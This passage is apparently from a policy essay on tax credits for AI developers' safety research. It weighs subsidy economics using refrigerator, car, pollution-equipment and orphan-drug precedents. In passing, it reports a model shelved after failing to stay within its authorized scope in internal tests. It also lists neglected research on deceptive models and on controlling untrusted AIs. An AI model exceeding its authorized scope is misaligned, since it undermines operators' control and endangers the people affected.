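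In their model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes a disaster more or less likely once AGI arrives depends on the size of the market. A safety credit that pays for work the developer would have done anyway gives it money to use as it likes, so the credit could speed up the race without adding any safety work.

The same model helps explain how a developer can sincerely ask for safety rules and still spend too little on safety. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that companies may support industry-wide rules because shared limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up with rivals. A developer's call for regulation is therefore poor evidence that it will do the work unpaid, and may even be a sign that it won't do the work unless its rivals do too.

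### What developers did in 2026

In September 2026, press reports said that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that a developer will give up revenue, at least for a while, over a safety problem. But businesses that use agents also want them to stay within their tasks, so OpenAI was protecting its customers as well as outsiders. A credit for research spending would not have rewarded this decision or OpenAI's earlier limits on Astra's cyber functions, because the main cost of both was lost sales.

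Companies may also delay a release for less admirable reasons. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may release a system too early when being first brings an advantage, but may also wait too long to learn from their rivals' experience. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI was waiting for others to go first. But an official can't tell from release dates alone whether a company is being careful or letting its competitors take the risk.

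Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Those engineers could have been building new features instead. Business customers want all three, so this is the kind of spending we would expect if no subsidy were needed. Outsiders may benefit too, for instance if better security stops criminals from stealing a powerful model.

Other decisions went the opposite way. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause is one of the most expensive things a developer can do for safety, because customers can move to a competitor that keeps going. Even a company known for its concern about safety decided it couldn't promise to pause regardless of what others did. This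 doesn't show that Anthropic spends less on safety research, and a credit worth a quarter of research costs would do little to offset the cost of a pause.

OpenAI's treatment of its superalignment team is the most direct evidence about spending. By Arbel's figures, the team got 1% to 2% of computing power instead of the promised 20%, so $18 million to $19 million of every $100 million of computing covered by the promise went to something else. No customer was waiting to buy the team's research, and managers preferred other uses for the computing power even though breaking a public promise was embarrassing.

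This shows how little the company valued more work of that kind, but not how much society would have gained from it. The team might have struggled to use ten times as much computing well. Still, this evidence undermines the idea that a developer's stated concern about severe risks is enough to get the research funded.

### Which research companies neglect

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for gaps in what developers publish. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They assigned each paper to the research area that fitted it best.

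| Research area | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Improve training on human judgments, especially where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what the calculations inside a model represent | 19 |
| Robustness | Improve behavior on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 |
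| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of deception or similar behavior and test remedies on them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage a model could do if it had harmful aims | 0 |

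The remaining eight papers covered honesty, power-seeking and removing dangerous knowledge from models. The area with the most papers is also the one that most clearly improves products. Interpretability, which had the second most, is harder to explain by sales alone. Companies may have studied it because it is safe to publish, helps their reputation or interests their researchers.

Delaney and colleagues also asked whether reputation, regulation or the prospect of more useful products would give companies more reason to work on each area in the future. They concluded that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design had few or no papers and that companies' incentives to work on them were unlikely to improve much, so those areas might progress slowly without outside money. Control research had no papers either, but they didn't list it with these areas, so a lack of papers was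 not enough to put an area on the list.

The count ended more than two years ago, and companies may have filled some of these gaps since. It also measures papers rather than spending, and a paper can take a few weeks of one person's time or millions of dollars of computing.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined a broader sample of 1,178 safety and reliability papers by five large AI companies and six US universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while their attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined. The study found gaps in research on medicine, finance, misinformation, addictive or persuasive features, and hallucinations.

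Hallucinations are a surprising item on that list, because customers care so much about them. Companies may be working on them without publishing the results. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing research that makes a system both safer and more capable can help a company's competitors. A lack of papers on commercially valuable work may therefore reflect secrecy rather than neglect. It is better evidence of neglect in areas such as multi-agent safety, where companies have little commercial reason to hide their results.

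A company that studies addictive features may find that it should make its product less engaging. As with sycophancy, it could lose customers by acting on what it finds, so it has a reason not to do the research.

### When competitors can copy the result

Safety research consists mostly of ideas and software, which spread more easily than factories or machines. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts that companies will keep improving established methods such as RLHF, but says that exploratory research, such as work on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, is undersupplied. This exploratory research also has large upfront costs and may produce nothing.

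Suppose a project costs $10 million and would produce a safety method worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $20 million, but no single developer will spend $10 million to gain $4 million. A 25% credit reduces the cost only to $7.5 million, and the credit would have to exceed 60% before one developer would go ahead alone. A rate that is higher than needed for product training can be far too low for this work, and a grant or a jointly funded project may do better.

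A developer could keep more of the benefit by hiding the method. That might make the research profitable, but the other four developers' systems would stay less safe. Arbel concludes that tax credits alone can't fully solve this problem. He suggests patents that require inventors to license safety methods to everyone at a modest price, and preference in government purchasing for companies that lead on safety. Both would reward companies for sharing what they find.

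Companies do some unpaid research even though others can copy it. The three companies published 80 safety papers in two and a half years, and Anthropic published its method for cheaper classifiers. Publishing helps companies recruit researchers and build a reputation. But they get these benefits from work that other people admire, which may not be the work that reduces the most harm.

### Where the no-subsidy case holds

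Firms are most likely to do safety work without a subsidy when customers notice a failure soon enough to switch products and the developer keeps most of the reward for fixing it. They are least likely to do it when safety measures drive customers away, or when nobody can see the benefit until a disaster happens.

| Kind of work | Would developers do enough unpaid? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, reducing false statements, making agents consistent | Probably | Customers notice mistakes and pay for fewer of them |
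| Refusals that protect a customer's brand | Probably | Business customers ask for them |
| Protecting agents from hidden hostile instructions | In part | Customers want protection, but some of the victims are outsiders |
| Refusing dangerous help that legitimate customers also want | In part | Refusals lose sales, though a disaster would hurt the developer too |
| Reducing flattery and addictive features | Probably not | Users may prefer the more harmful version |
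| Exploratory research on severe risks | Probably not | It has no immediate customers, and competitors can copy it |

Even the first two rows warrant only a "probably", because Tsoy's provider can spend too little on preventing errors that its clients would gladly pay to prevent. But the shortfall in that work is partial, and nobody has shown that it is large, whereas the developer may do no exploratory research at all.

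Work can also move up the table. Hobbhahn compares safety research to solar power, which first needed scientific discoveries and later needed large-scale manufacturing. In about five years, RLHF went from training simulated robots, which had no customers, to being a standard part of commercial chatbots. Monitoring for coding agents may be making a similar shift now. If businesses start buying monitors in large numbers, subsidizing them will make little sense, but research into failures that no customer has yet seen could still be worth funding.

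## Calculating whether the overlap is worth paying for

A developer that does safety work without a subsidy may still stop too early. Whether the government should pay it to do more depends on how much one more dollar of safety work would benefit the developer and everyone else.

### The last dollar sets the rate

The first million dollars that a developer spends on training a model to refuse fraud requests may win it many business customers. The tenth million wins fewer, because the training has already fixed the obvious failures. A developer that wants the most profit keeps spending until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. With a tax credit at rate $s$, each dollar of work costs it only $1-s$, so it continues until

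$$B'(x) = 1 - s$$

Here $x$ is total spending on the work and $B'(x)$ is the private payoff from the last dollar. For society as a whole, spending should continue until the last dollar brings back one dollar to the developer and outsiders combined:

$$B'(x^*) + E'(x^*) = 1$$

$E'$ is the external benefit of the last dollar, and $x^*$ is the best level of spending. Comparing the two equations gives the best rate for the credit:

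$$s^* = E'(x^*)$$

If the last dollar spent at the best level of safety spending brings 80 cents to the developer and 20 cents to outsiders, the best subsidy rate is 20%. The rate should be based on the benefit to outsiders at that level, not at today's level. The next dollar today might spare outsiders 40 cents of harm, but that figure usually falls as the work proceeds, so a 40% credit would lead the developer to do too much. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) derives the same rule for subsidies on energy-efficient appliances and shows that the rate should be lower when raising public money is itself costly.

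Under this rule, a private payoff is no reason to refuse a claim. Suppose a developer has earned $100 million from $20 million of training against fraud. It stops there because another $1 million of training would earn it only $900,000. If that extra training would also spare outsiders $400,000 of losses, society would gain $300,000 from it, regardless of how much the developer has already earned. A subsidy of just over $100,000 would be enough for the developer to go ahead.

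A large external benefit from past training is no reason to pay for more, either. Suppose the first $20 million of training has spared outsiders $500 million of losses, but the model now refuses to help with nearly all the scams that criminals try, and another $1 million of training would spare outsiders only $10,000. The extra training would bring total benefits of $910,000, so subsidizing it would leave society $90,000 worse off.

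### When an external benefit doesn't justify a payment

Buchanan and Stubblebine made the general version of this point in 1962. They called an external effect "Pareto-relevant" only if changing it could leave someone better off and nobody worse off, as *Anatomy of Market Failure II*, a post on the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem, explains. In practice, the people affected must gain enough from a change to be able to pay for it. Buchanan and Stubblebine concluded that observing an external effect isn't enough to justify intervention.

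The newsletter gives the example of a keen gardener whose flowers delight the whole street. A neighbor might offer her $20 to plant more. If she has already planted so many that $20 wouldn't persuade her to add any, the payment only moves money from the neighbor to her, so the neighbor has no reason to pay despite enjoying the flowers.

An AI developer can be in the gardener's position when its business customers insist that its model refuse to help make bombs. These refusals make people who never use the model much safer. But once testers can't find any wording that gets around them, spending another dollar on the same training doesn't change any of the model's answers, so $E'$ and the best subsidy are both zero.

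Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, complained that economists relied heavily on the concept without defining it rigorously. Haddock (2003), in *Irrelevant externality angst*, argues that many economists don't know the distinction between relevant and irrelevant external effects because their article has been neglected. He notes that even people who usually trust markets become more cautious when an effect reaches many people, because they can't easily negotiate with each other. That applies to fraud, since the millions of people who might receive a phishing email can't get together and pay a developer to prevent it. But their inability to bargain is a reason for the government to act only if there is a bargain worth making, so an official still has to ask what another dollar would achieve.

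### A $100 million example

Suppose developers together spend $100 million a year on some kind of dual-purpose work without a subsidy. The government then introduces a 25% credit on all of it. A simple way to describe their response is

$$\text{spending after the credit} = 100 \times 0.75^{-\varepsilon}$$

in millions of dollars. The elasticity $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) measures how strongly developers respond to the price. When the work becomes 1% cheaper, they do about $\varepsilon$% more of it. All the inputs in this example are illustrative, including $\varepsilon$, which nobody can observe for a safety credit that doesn't exist yet.

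If $\varepsilon = 1$, spending rises by $33.3 million to $133.3 million. The credit covers a quarter of that total, which is also $33.3 million, so the government pays one dollar for each extra dollar of work.

If $\varepsilon = 0.2$, spending rises to only $105.9 million. The government pays a quarter of that, or $26.5 million, and gets $5.9 million of additional work. Each extra dollar of work costs it about $4.50, because most of the credit goes to the $100 million that developers would have spent anyway. A credit that paid only for growth in spending would avoid much of this cost, if officials could tell how much developers would have spent without a credit.

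Suppose developers also relabel $50 million of ordinary product work and claim the credit on that too. The government pays another $12.5 million and gets no extra safety work for it. An extra dollar of real work now costs the government $1.38 if $\varepsilon = 1$, and about $6.60 if $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

The formula fits work that developers already do on a large scale, but not exploratory research that nobody is doing, because any percentage increase on zero is zero.

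### How much outsiders must gain

Paying $4.50 for an extra dollar of safety work is a better deal than it sounds, because much of that money moves from taxpayers to the developers' owners, who are members of society too. If we count their profits as part of society's gains, the subsidy has two real costs.

One is that the extra work is worth less to the developer than it costs. The first extra dollar is worth almost a dollar to the developer, or it would take a bigger credit to get it started. The last is worth 75 cents, because that is what the developer pays for it after the credit. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the private payoff from the last dollar is $100/x$, so the developer's total gain from the extra work is

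$$\int_{100}^{133.3} \frac{100}{x}\,dx = 100 \ln\frac{133.3}{100} \approx 28.8$$

The work costs $33.3 million and is worth $28.8 million to the developer, which leaves a shortfall of about $4.6 million, or 14 cents per extra dollar.

The other real cost comes from raising the money. Taxes discourage some work and investment, so a dollar of public spending costs the economy more than a dollar. Boomhower uses $1.30, within a range of $1.11 to $1.56 from research on the United States. At an additional 30 cents per public dollar, the $33.3 million credit costs the economy $10 million in lost output, or 30 cents per dollar of extra work.

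The credit is worth having only if each extra dollar of work brings outsiders more than about 44 cents of benefit, the sum of the 14 cents and the 30 cents.

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the shortfall is about $0.8 million on $5.9 million of extra work, or 13 cents per extra dollar. The lost output is 30% of $26.5 million, or $7.9 million. Because there is much less extra work, this comes to $1.34 per extra dollar. Outsiders must therefore gain at least $1.47 per extra dollar to cover both. The table also includes $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which matches the 15% response in Tsoy's model.

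| Response ($\varepsilon$) | Additional work | Cost of the credit | Public cost per extra dollar | Benefit to outsiders needed per extra dollar | The same, with $50 million of relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $1.00 | $0.44 | $0.55 |
| 0.5 | $15.5 million | $28.9 million | $1.87 | $0.69 | $0.94 |
| 0.2 | $5.9 million | $26.5 million | $4.47 | $1.47 | $2.11 |

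These thresholds depend heavily on the cost of raising public money. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and no relabeling, outsiders need to gain about 62 cents per extra dollar if a public dollar costs $1.11 instead of $1.30, and about $2.64 if it costs $1.56.

The thresholds also depend on whose gains count. A government might not want to count the profits of a rich company, especially if many of its shareholders live abroad. If it gives no weight to the developer's gains, the thresholds rise to $1.30 when $\varepsilon = 1$ and about $5.80 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. So two officials who agree on every fact about a technique could reasonably disagree about the credit.

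A credit that passes the test is better than no credit, but another rate might be better still. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and every extra dollar brings outsiders 50 cents. If public money cost nothing to raise, the best rate would be 50%, which matches the external benefit. If raising each public dollar costs 30 cents, the best rate is only 20%. Compared with no credit, the 20% rate leaves society about $2.3 million better off and the 25% rate about $2.1 million better off, while a 50% rate would leave it about $10.7 million worse off.

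There is a quick way to check whether any credit is worth starting. A 1% credit on $100 million costs about $1 million, which leads to $300,000 of lost output. It also produces about $\varepsilon$ million dollars of extra work. So the external benefit per extra dollar has to be greater than

$$\frac{0.3}{\varepsilon}$$

This is 30 cents when $\varepsilon = 1$ and $1.50 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Ordinary training on a chat product probably has a low $\varepsilon$. Its external benefit per extra dollar may also be small, in which case a credit isn't worth paying for. Testing safeguards against biological misuse could justify a credit even with a low $\varepsilon$, if another hour of testing prevents enough harm.

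### What happened with refrigerators in Mexico

Economists have measured this problem in programs that pay people to buy efficient appliances. In *A credible approach for measuring inframarginal participation in energy efficiency programs*, Boomhower and Davis (2014) studied a Mexican program that subsidized replacing 1.9 million old refrigerators and air conditioners between 2009 and 2012. Boomhower's thesis includes the full study.

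Households received about $170, $110 or $30, depending on how much electricity they had used over the previous year. A household just below a cutoff therefore got a larger payment than a nearly identical one just above it. Boomhower and Davis used billing records from almost 26 million households to compare those on either side of the cutoffs. They found no sign that households had changed their electricity use to qualify for more money.

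At one cutoff for air conditioners, 1.45% of households took part when the payment was $110 and 1.75% when it was $170. So 83% of those who took part at $170 would have done so for $110. Across the four cutoffs the study focused on, this share ranged from 69% to 84%.

Estimating what would have happened without any payment is harder because it requires extrapolating far beyond the cutoffs. Boomhower and Davis tried two assumptions about how demand falls as the price rises. Depending on the assumption, 54% or 43% of participants would have replaced their appliances anyway. The average payment was $152, but the government paid $269 to $328 for each replacement it caused.

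They then added up the costs and benefits to society. Each extra replacement brought $107 of benefits from less pollution and cost $168, including the lost output from raising the money. If they had assumed that the program caused every replacement, the cost would have looked like $122, much closer to breaking even. The program could still have been worthwhile under other assumptions, for instance if a ton of carbon dioxide did more than $73 of damage instead of the $34 they used. But they based the benefits on engineering estimates of the electricity saved, which were probably too high.

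The finding that about half the participants would have acted anyway can't be applied to AI, because Mexican households replacing a refrigerator have little in common with a handful of AI developers. With so few companies, it would also be hard to repeat the statistical comparison. In the $100 million example, at least 75% of the subsidized spending would have happened anyway, which is worse than in Mexico. But an hour of testing for biological misuse might help outsiders far more than a new refrigerator does, and a large enough benefit can justify a lot of wasted money.

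An earlier draft, *Free Riders and the High Cost of Energy-Efficiency Subsidies* (2013), describes two other ways a subsidy can achieve less than it appears to. In 2006 and 2007, the United States offered tax credits for buying a Toyota Prius when buyers already faced long waiting lists. Toyota couldn't supply more cars, so the credits did little or nothing to increase sales. A safety credit could have the same problem if experienced safety researchers are scarce and the money mostly raises their pay. Over several years, though, higher pay could attract more researchers and make the credit more effective.

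The other case is Cash for Clunkers, which paid Americans to replace old cars in the summer of 2009. By one estimate, the program caused about 370,000 of its nearly 680,000 purchases. But sales fell over the next 10 months, which suggests many of those buyers had only bought sooner. A developer might similarly bring next year's safety testing forward to claim a temporary credit. Testing earlier could be useful if it catches a dangerous flaw before release, but it wouldn't increase the total amount of testing.

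Paying for additional work isn't enough if the work does little for outsiders. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Residential Energy Efficiency Programs*, Allcott and Greenstone (2017) ran an experiment with 100,000 households and estimated that the programs they studied made society 18 cents worse off per subsidy dollar. One reason was that the subsidies were poorly matched to the damage from energy use. The energy savings were also only 58% of what engineers had predicted. A flat safety credit could also be poorly matched to harm, since it pays as much for filtering out rude jokes as for refusing to help someone make a virus. And a developer's internal test of a safeguard, like an engineer's prediction, may not match how well it works in practice.

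### When the extra work also does harm

So far the extra work has only helped outsiders. But dual-purpose work makes a product more valuable, and a more valuable product can also increase the risk to them. Let $e$ be the harm that an extra dollar of work prevents, and let $h$ be the harm that it causes by speeding up dangerous capabilities or encouraging riskier deployment. The benefit that belongs in the subsidy calculation is

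$$E' = e - h$$

If the work prevents 60 cents of harm and causes 25 cents, the net benefit is 35 cents. That is below the 44 cents needed when $\varepsilon = 1$, so the 25% credit isn't worth having, though a smaller one might be. If $h$ is larger than $e$, the best subsidy is negative, so the government should tax the work or leave it alone.

If each extra dollar of spending does 20 cents more harm than good, a stronger response to the credit increases the loss to society. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the credit leaves society about $9.9 million worse off, mostly because of the cost of raising the money. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the loss is about $21.2 million. An official who checks only whether the spending is additional would prefer the second case, even though it is more harmful.

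The harm may be unlikely but severe. If an extra dollar has a 90% chance of bringing a net benefit of 60 cents and a 10% chance of doing $3 of net harm, the expected benefit is only 24 cents. The work would look like a good investment most of the time, and the results of past projects might never reveal the problem.

Riskier deployment can cause harm even when the training works as intended. Suppose the training makes a model 20% less likely to do harm each time someone uses it. If the improvement leads people to use the model 30% more, total harm rises by 4%, because $0.8 \times 1.3 = 1.04$. Total harm would rise with any increase in use above 25%.

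The effect on total harm depends on where the extra use comes from, though. Imagine two equally popular models that are equally harmful per use. If one becomes 20% safer and takes 30% of its rival's use, total harm falls by 13%. If the same amount of extra use comes from people who weren't using either model, total harm rises by 2%. So in a crowded market, helping the safer product win customers from rivals can protect outsiders, but helping to expand the market may not.

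A safeguard can also lead a developer to release a model that it would otherwise have withheld. The right comparison is then between releasing the model with the safeguard and not releasing it at all. If the safeguard blocks 90% of attempted misuse, the release still exposes the public to the other 10%, instead of none. The release may be worthwhile because of the model's other uses, but it would be wrong to count the 90% as harm the subsidy prevented.

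These examples are hypothetical, so they don't show that dual-purpose work usually makes things worse.

### Subsidizing computing power

A government could also help AI developers by making computing power cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager modeled what happens when companies can use that help to make their systems either safer or more capable. Training on human feedback makes an AI system both safer and more attractive, so a subsidy for it resembles cheaper computing more than a credit for pure safety research does.

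In their model, companies compete to develop a powerful and potentially dangerous technology. Each company divides its spending between safety and performance. Better performance relative to its rivals makes a company more likely to win, and more safety makes a disaster less likely. The model also allows for more capable systems being harder to keep safe. A computer program repeatedly sets each company's spending to the best response to its rivals' choices, until no company would gain by changing its own.

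If the companies are identical and computing gets cheaper for all of them, a disaster becomes less likely when additional computing improves safety faster than performance, and more likely when it improves performance faster. In the second case, a higher price for computing would reduce the risk. Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models get larger, which suggests the effect could be small in either direction. But they compared models of different sizes, not different amounts of computing spent on safety, and harmless answers in a chat are a poor guide to preventing a disaster.

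The result changes if one company gets a subsidy so large that its rivals can't realistically compete. That company no longer has to worry much about performance and can spend heavily on safety, so the chance of a disaster can fall as low as the government likes. A small subsidy doesn't have this effect. The effect also depends on the company caring only about winning. If its managers want to build more powerful AI for its own sake, they may keep pushing performance after the competition has gone. The model also leaves out the other downsides of giving one company control of such a technology.

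The results are most complicated for moderate subsidies when companies differ. Jensen and his co-authors tried an example in which one company is twice as productive at improving performance, and a subsidy halves the price of computing. When the tradeoff between safety and performance is weak and any company could cause a disaster, subsidizing the leader is worse than subsidizing its rival, because the leader pulls further ahead and the rival sacrifices safety to keep up. When the tradeoff is stronger, subsidizing the leader can be the best policy, because a bigger lead lets it devote more of its spending to safety. When the tradeoff is very strong, the safest choice in the example is to subsidize nobody.

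Subsidizing the more safety-conscious company isn't always better either. In the main version of the model, "safety-conscious" means believing that safety is hard to achieve. Helping the safety-conscious company is better if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the two companies' beliefs are closer together, the same subsidy can increase the risk. The advantage also isn't guaranteed when every company could cause a disaster.

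In another version, the safety-conscious company would lose more from a disaster. Under many assumptions, it is then better to subsidize the less cautious company. Cheaper computing reduces that company's pressure to race and lets it spend more on safety. The cautious company won't sacrifice much safety to catch up, whereas the less cautious one would if its rival got the subsidy. But the government would be rewarding the company that cares less about safety, which would be hard to defend in public and might encourage others to care less too.

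These results held across the many combinations of inputs tested, but they haven't been proved mathematically. The companies in the model make their decisions only once, whereas real developers can respond to each other's releases for years. The modeled companies also value safety only because a disaster would cost them their winnings, which leaves out people who would put safety first even if it meant losing. And the subsidy applies to all computing, so the model doesn't cover a credit limited to safety testing. The paper suggests studying a subsidy that gives a company cheaper computing only if it commits to a certain level of safety.

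## Writing the eligibility rule for dual-purpose claims

A safety credit needs a rule for which of a developer's spending counts. Two published US proposals describe eligible work by subject, and most dual-purpose work fits their descriptions.

### What the two proposals would pay for

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a credit for 25% of a developer's spending in eight areas: governance, security, safety, fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. Axios reported in 2025 that the group was about to ask Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package.

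The memo describes alignment as "approaches to ensuring AI systems align with human values". RLHF easily fits that description because it trains a model on people's judgments. Using ratings to train a model to format its answers neatly could pass as human-AI collaboration, which covers "research on effective human-AI interaction paradigms". Work on making an agent more consistent could pass as safety, which includes robustness. The list has no criteria for whom the work protects or whether customers already pay for it.

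The proposal also requires a developer to publish its findings, redacted where necessary for security, and to maintain a public policy for managing dangerous capabilities. The developer's qualifying spending must exceed the previous year's. Haykel writes that this last condition makes the credit reward new investment instead of subsidizing existing investment.

His example instead applies the 25% rate to all $40 million of the fictional developer's spending and gives no figure for the year before. If that figure was $39 million, the developer would get nothing for spending the same amount again, but $10 million for spending $1 million more. Even if the $10 million is only income exempt from tax, as the example is literally worded, the exemption saves $2.1 million, more than twice the cost of the added spending. A developer just below the threshold therefore has a strong reason to find another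 $1 million of spending that it can call safety research. The Chinese tax cut that led firms to relabel their spending also had a threshold. Crediting only the amount above last year's spending would cut the payment to $250,000.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a package that includes a research credit and tax benefits for buyers of secure AI products. An earlier draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025), would reward basic and applied safety research. According to a review of that draft by the tax scholar Narotzki, eligible spending would include training staff in secure design, testing models against attacks, making their decisions easier to interpret, and alignment research to ensure that systems behave as intended. The draft would start with broad but verifiable categories and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favor work on capability.

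That is a sensible way to start a program, but an auditor who verifies that a developer spent money on alignment may still not know whether the work protected anyone. Ordinary product training could also qualify under this list, because training a chat model to follow instructions makes it behave as intended.

The credit for buyers has a more promising test. Arbel suggests that a business might get back 10% of what it spends on a certified AI service. Certification would focus on properties that the market doesn't fully price, such as safeguards against autonomous misuse. This criterion is closer to a test of external benefit than either list of research areas, though the government would also pay customers who had already chosen the certified service.

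### A developer doesn't need to divert anything

Arbel is probably right that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational, but a developer can benefit from a broad credit without one. Suppose it already plans to spend $70 million on RLHF for its chat product. Under a broad 25% credit, it can describe that work accurately and collect $17.5 million without moving any money or changing its plans. Claiming the credit is rational because it takes only paperwork. Auditing for false claims can't prevent this because the claim is true, so the government has to write a narrower rule.

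To compare possible rules, suppose the developer claims $100 million: the $70 million for RLHF, $20 million for safeguards against biological misuse and $10 million for safety tests whose results it publishes. Last year it spent $90 million on the same kinds of work. A credit on the full $100 million pays $25 million.

### Excluding work that pays for itself

The most obvious way to narrow the credit is to exclude work that makes money. US tax law has a rule like this for pollution equipment. Section 169 lets a company deduct the cost of certified equipment over 60 months instead of over its usual, longer life. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Five-Year Amortization of Pollution Control Facilities* likens the benefit to an interest-free loan, so it is worth much less than a credit of the same size.

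The U.S. Code's *Amortization of pollution control facilities* (2021) bars certification "to the extent" that profits from recovered waste "or otherwise" will pay back the equipment's cost. If a $10 million device captures a solvent that the plant can sell for a $4 million profit over the device's life, only $6 million of the cost qualifies for the faster deduction.

The IRS interprets "profits" narrowly. Its *Definitions* counts the expected proceeds from selling recovered waste, minus running and selling costs, but not the money a plant saves by reusing the waste. A plant that puts the solvent back into its own process can therefore deduct the full $10 million early. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies the equipment, and its *Guidelines for Certification* also exclude cost recovery through general revenues, since otherwise no profitable company could qualify.

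Copied word for word, this rule would make all $70 million of RLHF spending eligible. Nobody buys RLHF separately, so it earns money through subscriptions, which are general revenues. To exclude it, an official would have to estimate how many subscribers stayed because of the training. If the official decided that RLHF paid for itself and the other work didn't, the credit would fall to $7.5 million.

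Counting the whole private payoff causes a worse problem. Suppose a project costs $C$ and brings the developer $B$, which is less than $C$. Without a credit, the developer loses $C - B$. If the credit at rate $s$ covers only the cost that the project doesn't recover, the developer still loses

$$(C - B) - s(C - B) = (1 - s)(C - B)$$

If the rule subtracts a project's expected profit from its eligible cost, a project that would lose money without the credit still loses money at any credit rate below 100%. The credit therefore never changes the decision of a developer that cares only about profit and knows what the project will earn. For example, suppose research on a more precise biology filter would cost $10 million and win back $8 million of profit. A 25% credit on the full cost would be $2.5 million, enough to make the research worth starting. If the rule subtracts the $8 million first,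 the credit is only $500,000, and the developer would still lose $1.5 million.

A 25% credit can change a developer's decision to fund a project only if the project's private payoff is between 75% and 100% of its cost. Below that range the credit is too small to cover the loss, and above it the developer needs no help. A rule that excluded all work with a commercial payoff would therefore exclude every project the credit could affect. It makes sense to exclude work that more than pays for itself, but not work that recovers only part of its cost.

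### What Congress learned from orphan drugs

Congress tried a profit test for medicines and abandoned it within about a year. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies a tax credit and seven years of exclusive sales for developing drugs for rare diseases. At first, a drug qualified if there was "no reasonable expectation" of recovering its cost from US sales. *Innovation and the Orphan Drug Act, 1983-2009* (Kesselheim 2010) reports that officials found this hard to assess and companies didn't want to show the government their financial projections. *Rare Diseases Drug Development and AIDS* (Arno, Bonuck and Davis) says the industry wanted a test based on the number of patients instead, because it would avoid IRS scrutiny of profits.

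In 1984, Congress made the Orphan Drug Act cover any disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. Drugs for more common diseases can still qualify if the company can't expect to recover its costs, according to FDA's *The Story Behind the Orphan Drug Act*. In *The Orphan Drug Act at 35*, Bagley, Berger and colleagues (2019) quote a government inspector's report that called the threshold arbitrary and said it was based on estimates of how many people had narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis.

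An AI developer would be just as reluctant to show officials how many customers it expected a safeguard to win or lose. The equivalent of a patient count would be a list of activities that customers rarely pay for, such as looking for ways to misuse a model in biology. Officials would not need to estimate a developer's profits to check whether it had done that work.

A list can still let in profitable work, as the patient count did. Protropin, Genentech's growth hormone, had few patients. But according to testimony reproduced in Knowledge Ecology International's *Excerpts from "Comments on the Orphan Drug Act and Government Sponsored Monopolies"*, the market was up to 15,000 patients and $150 million of sales, and Genentech could certainly expect to recover its costs.

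Work can also become profitable after it qualifies. Pentamidine had orphan status when the AIDS epidemic greatly increased the number of patients who needed it, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the drug's price had quadrupled since 1984. An official at Lyphomed, which sold the drug, said the company had spent more than $23 million on research and couldn't recover this at the prices generic competitors would charge. Demand can therefore grow quickly enough to remove the original reason for an incentive, although the higher price doesn't show that the incentive was wasted.

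RLHF went from simulated robots to commercial chatbots in five years, so a list for AI safety needs regular revision. Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends that its credit expire after ten years, twice as long as that took. The IRS rule for pollution equipment forbids officials to recalculate profits if the price of recovered waste changes later. That certainty helps a company building a factory, but an AI developer decides what to spend on each new model, so Congress could revise the list every year or two without disrupting many long-term plans.

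Some drugs treat both rare and common diseases, which makes them the closest medical equivalent of dual-purpose work. Kesselheim found that 84 of 248 orphan products (34%) had approval for another use before they got orphan status. Bagley and colleagues warn that in such cases the Orphan Drug Act can reward companies for products they would have developed anyway. They also recognize that finding a new use for an old drug may take investment that nobody would otherwise make.

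Drug companies can also define their patients more narrowly. In the same study, 16% of orphan approvals from 2009 to 2015 were for a subset of a disease's patients identified by a biological marker. An AI developer could similarly label a whole training run "RLHF against biological misuse" because a few of its comparisons concern biology. The credit should cover only those comparisons and the extra training on them, much as a subsidy for a drug's rare use should cover the cost of testing it for the rare disease, not the cost of inventing it.

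The patient count has been workable despite these faults. Bagley and colleagues report that US regulators approved 10 drugs for rare conditions in the decade before 1983 and 274 between 2006 and 2015. We can't tell from the increase how many drugs the Act caused, since prices also rose and science improved. Still, a usable but imperfect list may well do more good than an exact test that officials can't apply.

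### Asking for the main purpose

A rule could instead admit work whose main purpose is safety. In guidance on air-pollution permits, which wasn't a subsidy program, EPA (2015) treated a change to a plant as a pollution control project only if its "primary function" was to reduce pollution. Replacing an old unit with a cleaner, more efficient one didn't qualify.

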